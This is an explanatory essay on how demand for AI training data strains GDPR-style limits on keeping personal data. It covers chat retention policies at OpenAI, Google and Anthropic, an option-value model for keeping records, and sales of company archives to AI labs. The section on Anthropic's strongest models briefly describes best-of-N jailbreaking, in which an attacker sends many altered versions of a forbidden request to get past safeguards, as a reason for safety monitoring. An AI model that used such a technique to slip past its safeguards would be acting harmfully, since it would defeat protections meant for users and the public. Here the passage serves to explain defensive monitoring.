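# AI training demand and the limits on keeping personal data

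## The rules on keeping personal data, and where AI training meets them

Data protection law governs what organizations may do with information about people. In Europe, it requires them to collect only the data they need for a stated purpose, and to erase the data or remove whatever identifies a person once that purpose has ended. Companies that develop artificial intelligence have a reason to keep the same data, because it may help train later models. An ordinary message to a chatbot can fall under these rules and also be useful for training.

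### The life of a chat message

Suppose a woman who owns the only bakery in her village asks ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, how to tell her staff that she will be away three mornings a week for dialysis. She has a free personal account and has never changed the settings. OpenAI receives her message and, under its *US privacy policy* of May 2026, also collects her internet address, the date and time, her browser and device type, and the general area she is writing from.

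By then she has already made one decision about how long the message will last, probably without noticing, by opening an ordinary ChatGPT chat instead of a temporary one. A temporary chat stays out of the user's history and out of training, though OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* sets no end date for ordinary chats, so the message stays in her account until she deletes it. OpenAI chose that default, and Google chose a different one for its Gemini assistant. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, chats disappear from a user's saved activity after 18 months unless the user picks 3 months, 36 months or no limit.

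While the message is in storage, somebody may read it. OpenAI lets authorized staff and contractors open users' content to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support, to handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. At some companies, a human review or an automated flag can extend how long a chat is kept. Google keeps copies of chats for up to three years if human reviewers have examined them, even if the user deletes her history. Under the terms in *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, may keep a chat for up to two years if its safety systems flag the chat as a breach of the usage policy. It may keep the scores those systems assign for up to seven years.

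The baker has not opted out of training, so OpenAI may also select her message for it. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company first takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training datasets. How long a training copy is kept is separate from how long the original message is kept. Anthropic may keep de-identified chats for up to five years if the user permits training, while OpenAI's privacy policy gives no period for such copies.

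A year later the baker deletes the conversation. It disappears from her account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI may keep a copy longer if it has already de-identified it and disconnected it from her account, or if it must keep it for security or legal reasons. A judge can also block deletion against the wishes of both user and company, as one did by ordering OpenAI to preserve chats during a lawsuit by *The New York Times*.

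### What the rules require

Most discussion of personal data uses the definitions in the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The baker never gave her name, but owning her village's only bakery and needing dialysis could still identify her. Her need for dialysis is also health data, which the GDPR prohibits using unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent.

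The law's duties apply to "processing", which it defines to include storage. A company that keeps the message on a disk therefore needs both a purpose and a legal ground for doing so, even if it has not used the data yet.

Three principles then govern what the company may hold and for how long. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, explain all of them with a pizza delivery service:

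- **Purpose limitation** forbids an organization to use data collected for one stated purpose for another that is incompatible with it. The pizzeria asks for an address in order to deliver a pizza, which is a specific purpose.
- **Data minimization** restricts the organization to data that the purpose requires. The pizzeria has no business asking about a customer's religion.
- **Storage limitation** allows data to identify people only for as long as the purpose requires. The pizzeria could delete the address after the delivery, though it might also keep it for a few months to spare returning customers the trouble of dictating it again.

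As the last example shows, the GDPR sets a standard for how long personal data may be kept, but no specific period. The organization that holds the data, which the law calls the controller, works out the period itself. The European Commission's *For how long can data be kept* advises companies to store data for the shortest time possible and to set time limits for erasing or reviewing it.

A controller can also change the data instead of deleting it. If OpenAI replaced the baker's account details with a random code and kept the key separately, her message would be pseudonymized. It would still be personal data, because anyone with the key could link it back to her. Data is anonymous only if nobody can connect it to a person by any means reasonably likely to be used. A bare count of how many thousand users asked about illness at work in March would normally qualify. Recital 26 of the preamble,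 as it appears in the law firm Alston & Bird's *GDPR*, places anonymous information outside the Regulation, so a company may keep it forever.

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their training copies as "de-identified", a term the GDPR does not define. Whether such a copy still counts as personal data depends on what the company removed from the text itself. If a baker's conversation mentions the bakery, the village and dialysis, unlinking it from the baker's account leaves those details in the text. If they remain, keeping the copy for five years needs the same justification as keeping any other personal data.

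### Where the deletion norm came from

The idea that records about people should expire is about as old as the computer data bank. In 1970 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, declared that data banks should hold only "the necessary minimum of information required".

The best-known early statement of these rules is *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a 1973 report for the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare by an advisory committee under Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation. It proposed five principles of fair information practice. No record system should be secret. People should be able to find out what a record about them contains, to correct it, and to stop information obtained for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. Anyone who keeps records should make sure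 that they are reliable and prevent their misuse.

None of the five mentions erasure, which appears further down, among the detailed safeguards. These would have required organizations to "eliminate data from computer-accessible files when the data are no longer timely", publish their retention practices every year, and let people contest the need to keep data about them. The committee's test was timeliness, probably because stale data can lead to an unfair decision about someone's qualifications or benefits, a concern raised in a neighbouring safeguard. The modern concern is broader, because it also covers accurate records that are no longer needed for their original purpose.

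The Council of Europe's *Resolution (73) 22* (1973) addressed time more directly, asking for rules on how long organizations could keep or use certain categories of information. *The Right of Oblivion, Data Culling and Conservation*, a history from the British Society for Computers and Law (SCL), recounts that the drafters suggested programming computers to erase data automatically when the period ended, but denied that they were creating a "right of oblivion". The history also points out that the scheme was flawed because nobody can set a sensible period for a category of data without knowing who holds the data and why.

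The Council's 1980 data protection convention dealt with this by letting organizations keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose of storage required. They could keep data in any other form indefinitely, which is where companies' current latitude with anonymous data comes from. The European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive adopted both rules, and the GDPR repeats them almost word for word. Businesses saw early on that the discretion lay in judging how long data was needed. According to SCL, before Britain passed its first data protection act in 1984, organizations that held data argued that they should make that judgment themselves.

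After 1973, according to Hoofnagle and colleagues, the US Congress applied the fair information principles in earnest only to the federal government and credit reporting, while Europe applied them to nearly everyone. American deletion duties therefore developed sector by sector. For instance, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 lets parents forbid an online service from continuing to keep their child's information.

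The GDPR, which began to apply in May 2018, mostly raised the penalties for ignoring rules that already existed. Under the old regime, the French regulator fined Facebook 150,000 euros in 2017, the most it could impose. The GDPR brought eight-figure fines. Its preamble also says controllers should set time limits for erasure in advance, so a company that collects a message should already know when it will delete it.

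### Keeping data, training on it and keeping the model

Developers train a language model in stages that draw on different people's data. In pre-training, they run enormous amounts of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next word well. Much of this text comes from the public web. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* acknowledges that it may incidentally include personal information, so the training data can include information about people who have never used ChatGPT. Post-training then refines the model's answers with more selective material, such as examples from paid trainers and conversations with users. A blog post the baker published in 2019 could enter during pre-training, while her message about dialysis would more likely enter during post-training.

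To use its training data, OpenAI relies on legitimate interest, a ground in the GDPR that allows a company to use data without consent if the use is necessary and people's rights do not outweigh it. OpenAI sets no fixed retention period, but says it keeps the data for as long as reasonably necessary to develop and improve its models and for related scientific research, with periodic reviews.

A company can keep data without training on it, though public debate often conflates the two. If the baker switches off training, OpenAI will not train on her new conversations, but it will still store them until she deletes them. It also stores its business customers' chats, and by default does not train on them. Opting out of training therefore doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps saved chats. At Google and Anthropic, the training choice does affect how long chats are kept. Google has a single setting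 that both saves chats and allows training on them, and when a user turns it off, the company ordinarily keeps new chats for 72 hours instead of the default 18 months. Anthropic's five-year retention period applies only to users who permit training.

Once a training run ends, the model can answer questions without the dataset, and the developer could in principle erase every chat used in the run. A developer who keeps the chats does so for another purpose, such as training the next model or checking why this one behaves as it does.

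Keeping the trained model is a third act, and deleting the data does not undo it. Anthropic says that if a user deletes a chat, it will not train future models on it, but the chat stays in training runs already under way and in models already trained. How much of the chat a model actually retains is disputed. OpenAI says its models keep no copies of what they learn from. Yet it also removes duplicates from its training data to reduce the risk that a model will repeat that data, a precaution that makes sense only because models can memorize some passages.

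Storage limitation governs how long the company may keep the baker's message. Purpose limitation and the need for a legal ground govern whether the company may train a model on it. After training, the law applies to the model only if the model itself contains personal data. A company can comply on one of these points and still be in breach on another.

The first of them raises the deepest difficulty, because storage limitation works only if somebody can say what the data is for. The lawyer Thomas Helbing writes in his commentary *Storage Limitation (Article 5(1)(e) GDPR)* that "without a specified purpose, no storage period can be determined". A pizza shop needs a delivery address until the pizza arrives, or at the latest until the customer stops ordering. It is hard to say when a training record is no longer needed. Suppose OpenAI finds in two years that its newest model gives poor advice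 about illness at work. The baker's message would then be valuable for a use that nobody could have described to her when she wrote it.

Hoofnagle and colleagues see the clash as fundamental because machine learning is meant to find patterns that people did not anticipate. They count "product development" and "optimizing services" among the purposes too vague to satisfy the law. Google's notice, for comparison, lists developing new services among the uses of Gemini data and extends those uses to its generative models. The GDPR does permit longer storage for scientific research and statistics, with safeguards. Helbing reads that exception as allowing some storage for operations that nobody has yet specified. How far a commercial developer can rely on such flexibility is contested.

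European legislators kept purpose limitation even though they knew of the objection that it was out of date. The storage rule grew out of the view, in the words SCL quotes, that nobody may store personal data merely because it "might perhaps come in handy in any unforeseeable future". Training data often proves useful in ways that nobody could have foreseen when it was stored.

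## Why the prospect of training makes companies keep data

Because a company cannot undo a deletion, even a small chance that data will be useful later can justify keeping it. Suppose a company erases a user's message about dialysis today and finds in two years that such messages would improve its next model. It can no longer use that message. Had it kept the message and never needed it, it could still have deleted it then, losing only the cost of storing and guarding it.

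Economists call this kind of position an option, meaning a right that the holder can use later or let lapse. A company that stores data has the option to train on it, and that option matters most when the company could not collect the data again. A developer that deletes its copy of the baker's 2019 blog post can probably download the post again, but a company that deletes her private message may be deleting the only copy.

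### A rule for keeping or deleting

Let p be the chance that the company will use a record, and V what the record would then be worth to it. Let λ (lambda) be the chance that a breach exposes the record in the meantime, and L the company's own loss if that happens. A company that looks only at its own accounts keeps the record if

p·V > storage cost + λ·L

Some invented figures illustrate the rule. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company will train on the baker's chat, and that the chat would then be worth $2. The expected value of keeping it is 20 cents. Storage costs 1 cent, and a 2% chance of a breach that would cost the company $3 adds an expected cost of 6 cents. The company keeps the chat because it expects to gain 13 cents, even though there is a 90% chance that it will never train on it.

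This sum leaves out the baker's own loss. If her customers or her insurer learned about the dialysis, she might lose far more than the company would. Even if she lost only $20, a 2% chance of that loss would cost her 40 cents on average, leaving the company and the baker together 27 cents worse off than if the company had deleted the chat. Economists call her 40 cents an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the decision-maker.

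With these figures, the company gains from keeping any record it has more than a 3.5% chance of using. If we count the baker's loss too, keeping a record is worthwhile only when that chance is above 23.5%. Between those two thresholds, the baker loses more than the company gains.

A fine for keeping data too long could close the gap only if the company expected to pay more than 13 cents per record on average. A 1% chance of a $13 fine per record would just reach that threshold. Compensation for victims works similarly, by adding part of the baker's $20 to L. Both work only if the company believes somebody will notice and act.

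Companies do not publish their estimates of p or V, but outsiders can look at how much other text is left for developers to train on and what buyers pay for private records.

### How much public text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates when language models will have used up the text that people have published online. A 2024 revision estimates that the pages search engines index hold about 510 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process, each about 0.8 of an English word. It estimates that only 10% to 40% of this text, after the removal of duplicates, is good enough for training. But developers can train on good text several times, which the paper treats as equivalent to having up to five times as much of it. After both adjustments, the usable supply is about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, according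 to Epoch AI, the research group where the researchers work.

In 2024 the largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Four more years of that growth would bring them to about 330 trillion tokens in 2028, roughly the whole supply. The full model, which also allows for limits on computing power, gives a median date of 2028 and a range of 2026 to 2032. The date comes about a year earlier if developers train on more text than is strictly efficient, as many do to get good enough performance from a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

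According to PBS, the researchers predicted in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2026, then pushed the date back, partly because developers had learned to get more out of the data they had.

In 2026, the first year of the revised range, many people in the industry talk as if the supply has already run out. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, dated its end to late 2024. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Voracious Appetite for Data Imperils Key Privacy Principles* (2025) that "pretty much everything that can be scraped and processed" had been. These statements are about collecting the useful text, whereas Villalobos and colleagues forecast when a single training run would use all of it. Outsiders can hardly check either claim, because some leading developers keep the size of their models' training sets secret. OpenMined's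 *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* rejects the idea that the supply is gone, and notes that almost all of these models were built on data from the public web.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a thousand trillion tokens of text outside the public web. Yet adding all of it to the public web would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand was growing so fast. They also doubted that developers could use much of it, because the text is probably of lower quality than web pages, rival companies hold different parts of it, and training on it would be "a grave violation of the privacy" of its writers. So if private records are worth a lot to developers, it is probably much more for their content than for their volume.

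### What buyers pay for private records

King expects the data people produce in chatbots and online conversations to keep rising in value. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, using leaked documents, that OpenAI already has people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve its models, and that some of the prompts contain sensitive personal information. Having people read chats is slow, so OpenAI presumably finds something in them that it cannot get from web pages. Villalobos and colleagues thought that models would probably have to learn from interactions with the world, perhaps including users' messages, to ever surpass human knowledge of the world.

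Chat logs have no public price, but Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay $60 million for access to posts on the discussion site Reddit. King cites the deal as a sign of how badly developers need text. Anyone can read most Reddit posts for free, so the price presumably covers permission and convenient access as well as the text.

The clearest evidence comes from a newer trade in companies' internal archives. Developers of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, want examples of people doing office work. *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, describes a possible example. A support ticket records that an employee cannot log in to a website. Engineers discuss the cause on Slack, a workplace chat service, then one of them emails the solution and another changes the code. Together the four records show how to fix a fault, but without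 the Slack discussion they would not show how the engineers diagnosed it. Records like these are worth more together than apart, so a rule based on each record's separate value will understate a company's reason to keep them all.

Much of the early supply came from companies that were closing. When the transcription company cielo24 shut down, it sold 13 years of Slack messages, emails and support tickets for "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to a *Forbes* article excerpted in beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data*. It found the buyer through SimpleClosure, which helps startups wind down. By October 2026, SimpleClosure's data marketplace had handled more than 150 deals, and 47% of the firm's closures included a sale of code or data, according to *MIT Technology Review*, as summarized in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026).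 Most sellers receive modest sums. Keelan Miskell, who closed a crypto startup, got about $25,000 for its code and expected perhaps $15,000 more for the contents of its Slack, Google, Notion and Figma accounts.

Buyers have since turned to healthier companies. Eight days after the startup Warmly announced that a larger firm would acquire it, the data company Mercor offered Warmly up to $300,000 for its internal records. Warmly's chief executive, Max Greenwald, refused that offer and several similar ones. Protege, a company that helps businesses prepare data for sale, had handled at least $100 million in deals by August 2026, up from about $30 million a year earlier. *WIRED* saw pitches from brokers who offered companies between $350,000 and $1.8 million for their files. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) recounts that the brokers also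 called public data exhausted and put AI labs' spending on private data at more than $45 billion. Brokers make these claims to persuade companies to sell, so the sums offered are better evidence of demand than the spending figure.

This trade gives more companies a reason to keep data. A transcription company with no plans to build a language model used to have a p near zero. Now that it can sell its archive to someone who builds them, p is the chance of finding a buyer.

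The largest known sale is of internal data from Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier that stopped flying in May 2026. Google won the bankruptcy auction with a bid of $10 million, ahead of Mercor's $7.5 million. According to Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026), the package includes about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages. The bid comes to at most 1.7 cents a message, since it also covers spreadsheets, software code and much else.

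Whether keeping an archive is profitable can depend on whether one counts messages or people. Many of the costs of a breach, such as notifying victims, arise once per person, so a breach does not cost a company $3 for every message in the archive. A company that applied the rule message by message might well delete everything, because a price of 1.7 cents is far below the $2 in the worked example. But the Spirit archive also includes about 176,000 employee records, and $10 million comes to roughly $57 for each of those.

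The sale also had a visible externality, since the airline receives the $10 million while its former staff bear much of the harm if their messages ever come to light. The deal excludes 97.5 million passenger profiles, according to George Washington University's *Google Buys Spirit Airlines Data to Boost AI Capabilities* (2026), but it includes the employee records. The flight attendants' union, quoted by Fortune (2026), complained that employee data was "far more confidential than the customer data" yet had much less protection.

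The union won some of that protection by objecting in court. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Google agreed to exclude health data, drug and alcohol test results and disciplinary records, to have an independent assessor check the de-identified data, and never to try to re-identify anyone. The union then withdrew its objection, and the judge approved the sale in November. Most workers have no union to bargain for them. Mary Fosse, who is sponsoring a bill in Washington State to restrict such sales, told the *Seattle Times* that state law lets employers treat workers' messages "essentially like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs" (Wilkins, 2026, *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*).

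None of these sales proves that a company kept its records in order to sell them. Spirit's employee records go back to 1986, according to EcomCrew's *Google Buys Spirit Airlines’ Internal Data for $10 Million to Train AI*, when companies weren't saving personnel files to train language models. Spirit probably kept them out of habit, or for legal and operational reasons, and later found a buyer. But the sales give other companies a reason to hesitate before deleting records. Evidence that companies have acted on that reason has to come from their retention policies.

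### Whether more data is better

The case for keeping everything assumes that developers will want a great deal of it, and the people interviewed by Bloomberg Government disagreed about whether they will. D. Reed Freeman Jr., a privacy lawyer at ArentFox Schiff, said that a large language model needs "an extraordinary amount of data". He argued that companies could not train at all if a state allowed them to use data only for the purpose for which a consumer had given it. King thinks the rising value of personal data "flies in the face" of data minimization, and said she was curious which would win.

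Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, thinks developers are wrong to believe that more data is always better. She said that a company that trains on huge amounts of unsorted text builds its model on conspiracy theories, stolen information and errors. King gave the example of a Meta tool trained on Facebook and Instagram posts, which she compared to "a caffeine-addled teenager".

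Eduardo Ustaran, a partner at the law firm Hogan Lovells, suggested that concern for quality could reconcile AI with data minimization. If developers train only on data that the task requires, they can more credibly claim to collect only what they need. They might also save money, since more data takes more time and energy to process. His main example was the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose model he described as equal to its rivals and "developed with a lot less data". He gave no figures for how much data DeepSeek or its rivals used, so the example is weak evidence.

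Experiments with web text support Schroeder's point more firmly. Villalobos and colleagues describe work by Marion and colleagues, who removed the worst text from a large collection of web pages in stages. Their models did best when about a tenth of the text was left. Training repeatedly on that tenth appeared to work as well as adding the rest back in.

Other results in the same survey support collecting more data. Careful filtering of web pages has produced training sets that beat those drawn from hand-picked sources, so a developer may do better to filter a huge, messy collection than to start with a small, tidy one. The gains from filtering are also limited. Marion and colleagues found that pruning a dataset helped less than tripling its size would have. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that selecting data was not an especially promising way to overcome a data shortage.

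The evidence is thinner for workplace records. Nick Heiner, who leads the work on agents at the data company Surge AI, told *MIT Technology Review* that varied and detailed conversations can make one firm's Slack archive more valuable than all of another firm's messages, emails and calendars. Age probably matters too, since an agent can learn little from a 2013 support ticket about a program that nobody uses any more. But cielo24 got one sum for its whole archive, so the value of its oldest years cannot be worked out from the price. According to Newsroom America, no company has released tests that compare training on real archives with the alternatives.

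One alternative is synthetic data, which AI models generate. It works well where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, programming and games. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for instance, learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic examples. When Villalobos and colleagues revised their paper in 2024, the evidence that synthetic data works for ordinary language was mixed. Models trained repeatedly on the output of other models tend to produce more uniform and less realistic text, although mixing in human writing helps.

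Synthetic data does not always reduce the demand for real records, because some firms use real records, such as old emails, to create it. Surge AI buys company archives to build simulated workplaces where agents can practise tasks. A competitor, micro1, has built a mock holding company for the same purpose. Its founder, Ali Ansari, says AI companies need the "noise" of real working life to test their models accurately.

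A company may want to keep all its records even if most turn out to be useless for training, because developers usually sort data when they train, long after collecting it. Suppose ten of a hundred chats will be worth $2 each and the rest nothing, but the company cannot yet tell which are which. The average chat is worth 20 cents. Keeping a chat costs 7 cents in the earlier example, so the company keeps all hundred and plans to pick out the good ones later.

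Ustaran's reconciliation would therefore work only if companies picked out the useful data early and deleted the rest. In this example, finding the ten good chats now and erasing the other ninety would save the company $6.30 in storage and breach costs. It would save the company and its users $42.30 in total, because ninety people would no longer risk having their conversations leaked. A company that considers only its own costs will pay up to 6.3 cents a chat for early sorting, even though it is worth 42.3 cents a chat to the company and its users combined.

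## How AI companies have changed their retention periods

If companies keep data because they hope to train on it, their retention periods should be longer for data they may train on than for data they may not. Outsiders can check this because companies publish their retention periods. A study of six developers' privacy policies describes industry practice in 2025. Changes that Anthropic and Google made between August 2025 and November 2026 are better evidence of why companies keep data, because in several of them a company set different periods for data it trains on and data it does not.

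### The privacy policies of six developers

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compared the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which together have, by some estimates, nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. Jennifer King, the Stanford researcher who expects chat data to keep rising in value, led the study. King, Klyman and colleagues started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to narrower policies and help pages. They also opened a new account with each chatbot to see which documents a new user is shown. They coded the resulting 28 documents by hand, using a scheme based mainly on California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's coding.

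The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policy does not mention AI training. The researchers relied instead on a notice inside its Nova chatbot, and their summary table marks the company "Not Specified". Anthropic started training on chats by default only in August 2025, after the researchers had collected the policies.

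The paper's table lists Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as not doing so. Elsewhere, the paper finds that all six appear to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. The table's narrower finding is safer to rely on, because the paper's examples for Google and Anthropic are periods of three and five years, not indefinite retention.

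King and colleagues argue that the shortage of text gives developers an incentive to collect as much as they can from their own customers, and that this may undermine data minimization. Their findings are consistent with that argument but can't be used to test it, because all six companies in the sample train on chats and their retention periods can't be compared with those of a company that doesn't. Three of the six train on chats without keeping them forever. Long retention is also older than chatbots. Google used to store search queries indefinitely, and only moved to a default of 18 months in 2020. OpenAI keeps saved chats whether or not the user permits training, probably in part because people like to go back to old conversations.

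A policy describes what a company reserves the right to do, often with the word "may", and only someone with access to the company's systems could confirm what it does. In the 2025 documents, for example, only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. OpenAI now describes a comparable step on its help pages. It may have added the step since, or it may already have been doing it without mentioning it in the documents that the researchers read. King and colleagues also found that no policy gave details of how the company stores chats or when it unlinks them from the user's identity.

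Even careful readers can find the documents hard to interpret. The paper's text lists Google among the companies with no clear way to opt out of training, but its table lists Google as offering one. The confusion is understandable, because users had to stop saving their Gemini chats to opt out of training on them.

The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can require companies to follow their stated retention policies, so companies have some reason not to understate what they keep.

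### Anthropic's five years

Before 28 August 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had opted in, and it kept chats for 30 days by default. *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy* records that the company had adopted the 30-day period in an earlier revision of its terms. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) changed both rules, and Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training on them and for 30 days if not.

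Suppose the baker had asked Claude her question about dialysis on 1 December 2026. If she refuses to allow training, the retention period ends on 31 December 2026, unless Anthropic's safety systems flag the chat. If she allows it, Anthropic may keep the chat until December 2031, about 60 times as long.

Anthropic presented the change to existing users as a choice in a pop-up window, and after 8 October they could not keep using Claude without choosing. But the new terms changed the default, so users who previously had to enable training now have to disable it. Wheeler (2025) recorded this change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for the Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms of service.

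Anthropic said it extended the period to "better support model development and safety improvements". The safety improvements also involved training, at least in part, because Anthropic wanted to make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless chats. If it needed five years of chats to catch people who abuse Claude, it would also need them from users who refuse training, perhaps especially from those users, since scammers can opt out too. But it deletes those users' chats after 30 days. Training, including the training of safety systems, is therefore the best explanation for the five-year period. The rule for keeping or deleting data also predicts this pattern, because when a user refuses, the chance that the company will train on her chat falls to about zero, which removes most of its reason to keep the chat.

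The five-year rule applied only to new chats and to old ones that the user resumed.

Anthropic also applied the five-year period to feedback on Claude's answers. According to Google's Gemini privacy pages from October 2026, when a user who has turned off saving sends feedback, Google also receives up to the last 24 hours of her chats and may keep them for up to three years. Feedback is especially useful for training because it shows which answers people liked, and both companies keep it far longer than an ordinary chat from someone who has opted out.

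The new terms exempted business customers, including those on Claude for Work and the government and education versions, and developers who use Claude through its programming interface. King and colleagues found the same division across the industry, and criticized it as a two-tier system in which consumers have to ask for the privacy that businesses get by default.

### Google's search histories

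In the summer of 2026, Google added AI training to the uses of records it was already keeping. It moved seven services (Search, Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Translate and News) from an older control, Web & App Activity, to a new one, Search Services History. Google's *Find & manage Search Services History* lists training generative AI models among the uses of this history. *Google to stop blocking search history* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Google announced by email that it would begin training on data from these services.

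Google did not change the retention period for the history itself, which users choose and can make unlimited. But it disconnects the data it uses for training from the user's account and keeps that data for up to four years. If the baker looks up dialysis clinics on Google Maps and has her history erased automatically after a much shorter time, Google may keep a training copy of that search for years after that.

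Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations* explains that the company carried over each user's Web & App Activity setting to Search Services History. A user might have left the old setting on years earlier to get better recommendations, and that choice now covered AI training as well. The new history could also include images and audio, depending on another setting.

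People who objected had to turn the history off, which meant losing the record of their new searches and some of the features that depend on it. Google could still use any past history they had not deleted. According to Smalley, many recipients had missed the email because its subject line did not mention AI. Users and privacy advocates criticized the company, and in August a class-action law firm announced it was investigating.

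Storing data gives a company the option to use it later for other purposes. Google had saved people's searches to tailor results, recommendations and advertisements, and it still had them when it wanted material for AI training. If it had deleted each search within days, it could have trained only on new ones.

On 30 November Google made a partial concession, announcing a setting that lets people refuse training and keep their history (*We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History*, 2026). *Google Search will let you opt out of AI training* (McNeal, 2026) adds that the setting covers only future activity and will reach users worldwide over the coming months. Google's announcement named Search, Maps and Shopping, and Smalley found it unclear whether the other four services are included. Users are still included in training unless they opt out.

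This concession limits training but not how long Google stores data. Google may even hold more data than before, because people who turned off their history to avoid training can now turn it back on.

### Gemini's two months

Google had made a similar change to its Gemini assistant two weeks earlier. Until then a single setting, Keep Activity, controlled both saving and training, and turning it off cut storage from the default 18 months to 72 hours. The setting was on by default for adults, according to *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, which checked Google's help pages on 8 November.

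McNeal (2026), in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*, reported on 17 November that Google was starting to let people save their chats without contributing to training. In the same update, Google said it would keep the chats of people who choose not to save them for around two months, roughly 20 times as long as before.

For users who had turned off Keep Activity to protect their privacy, the change extends storage from three days to about sixty. It could shorten storage for users who never open the settings. McNeal reports that history and training are both off by default in the new version. If that holds for their accounts, Google will keep their new chats for two months without training on them. It used to keep their chats for 18 months and train on them.

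McNeal gives no reason for the longer period. Training is a poor explanation, because the steps he lists for turning on training begin with turning on history. This suggests that Google still does not train on the chats of people who leave history off.

The purposes Google gave in October for the old 72-hour copies are a better guide. It used them to answer the user, with the last 24 hours of the chat as context, and to protect itself, its users and the public. It also wanted a copy in case its systems failed. Replying to a user or recovering from a crash should not take two months, but looking for abuse might, since it can involve comparing many conversations over several weeks. Safety monitoring is therefore the most likely explanation.

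Google may also gain a little for product development. Its October notice said that it can turn chats into anonymized data to improve its services regardless of users' settings, and a longer retention period would give it more time to do that. But this hardly explains why Google would store chats longer for the users who contribute least and, apparently, stop training by default on everyone else's chats.

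### Thirty days for Anthropic's strongest models

Some businesses have zero data retention agreements with Anthropic, under which the company does not store their prompts or Claude's answers. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is on general release, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* set a 30-day retention period on every platform that offers them. Other customers noticed no difference because Anthropic was already storing their data.

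Anthropic's reason was that it can recognize some attacks only by looking at many requests together. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Any single version may look like an odd but harmless question. Espionage or data extortion campaigns can also be spread over many requests. Anthropic could not compare these requests if it erased each one after answering it.

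Anthropic later gave a reason for monitoring trusted customers as well. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) described cases in which people had stolen or misappropriated business customers' credentials. A thief who logged in as a bank would be covered by the bank's zero retention, and Anthropic would struggle to notice unusual activity on the account.

Anthropic also promised not to train new Claude models on this data or use it for anything other than safety. A commenter in lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* quotes this promise and objects that Anthropic committed to deleting the data after 30 days only in "almost all cases". The exceptions are safety investigations and legal duties to keep data. Only a small group of approved reviewers can see the data, and they cannot copy or download it or alter the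 log of their access.

The design of the rule supports the promise. Customers with zero retention could keep it by using the company's other models, but a company looking for training data would have little reason to leave out those conversations. It would also probably keep the data for longer than 30 days, since the company had judged five years useful for consumers' chats.

Customers still objected. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch* called the policy "a big unforced error", especially because OpenAI and other rivals still offered zero retention. In August OpenAI announced a system for monitoring safety without keeping customers' prompts or the model's answers, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

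On 1 September, twelve weeks after the rule took effect, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that stores the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. It said it had developed the system with more than 100 customers in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can have zero retention on the Fable models. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that by 23 November business customers could keep prompts and answers on their own servers.

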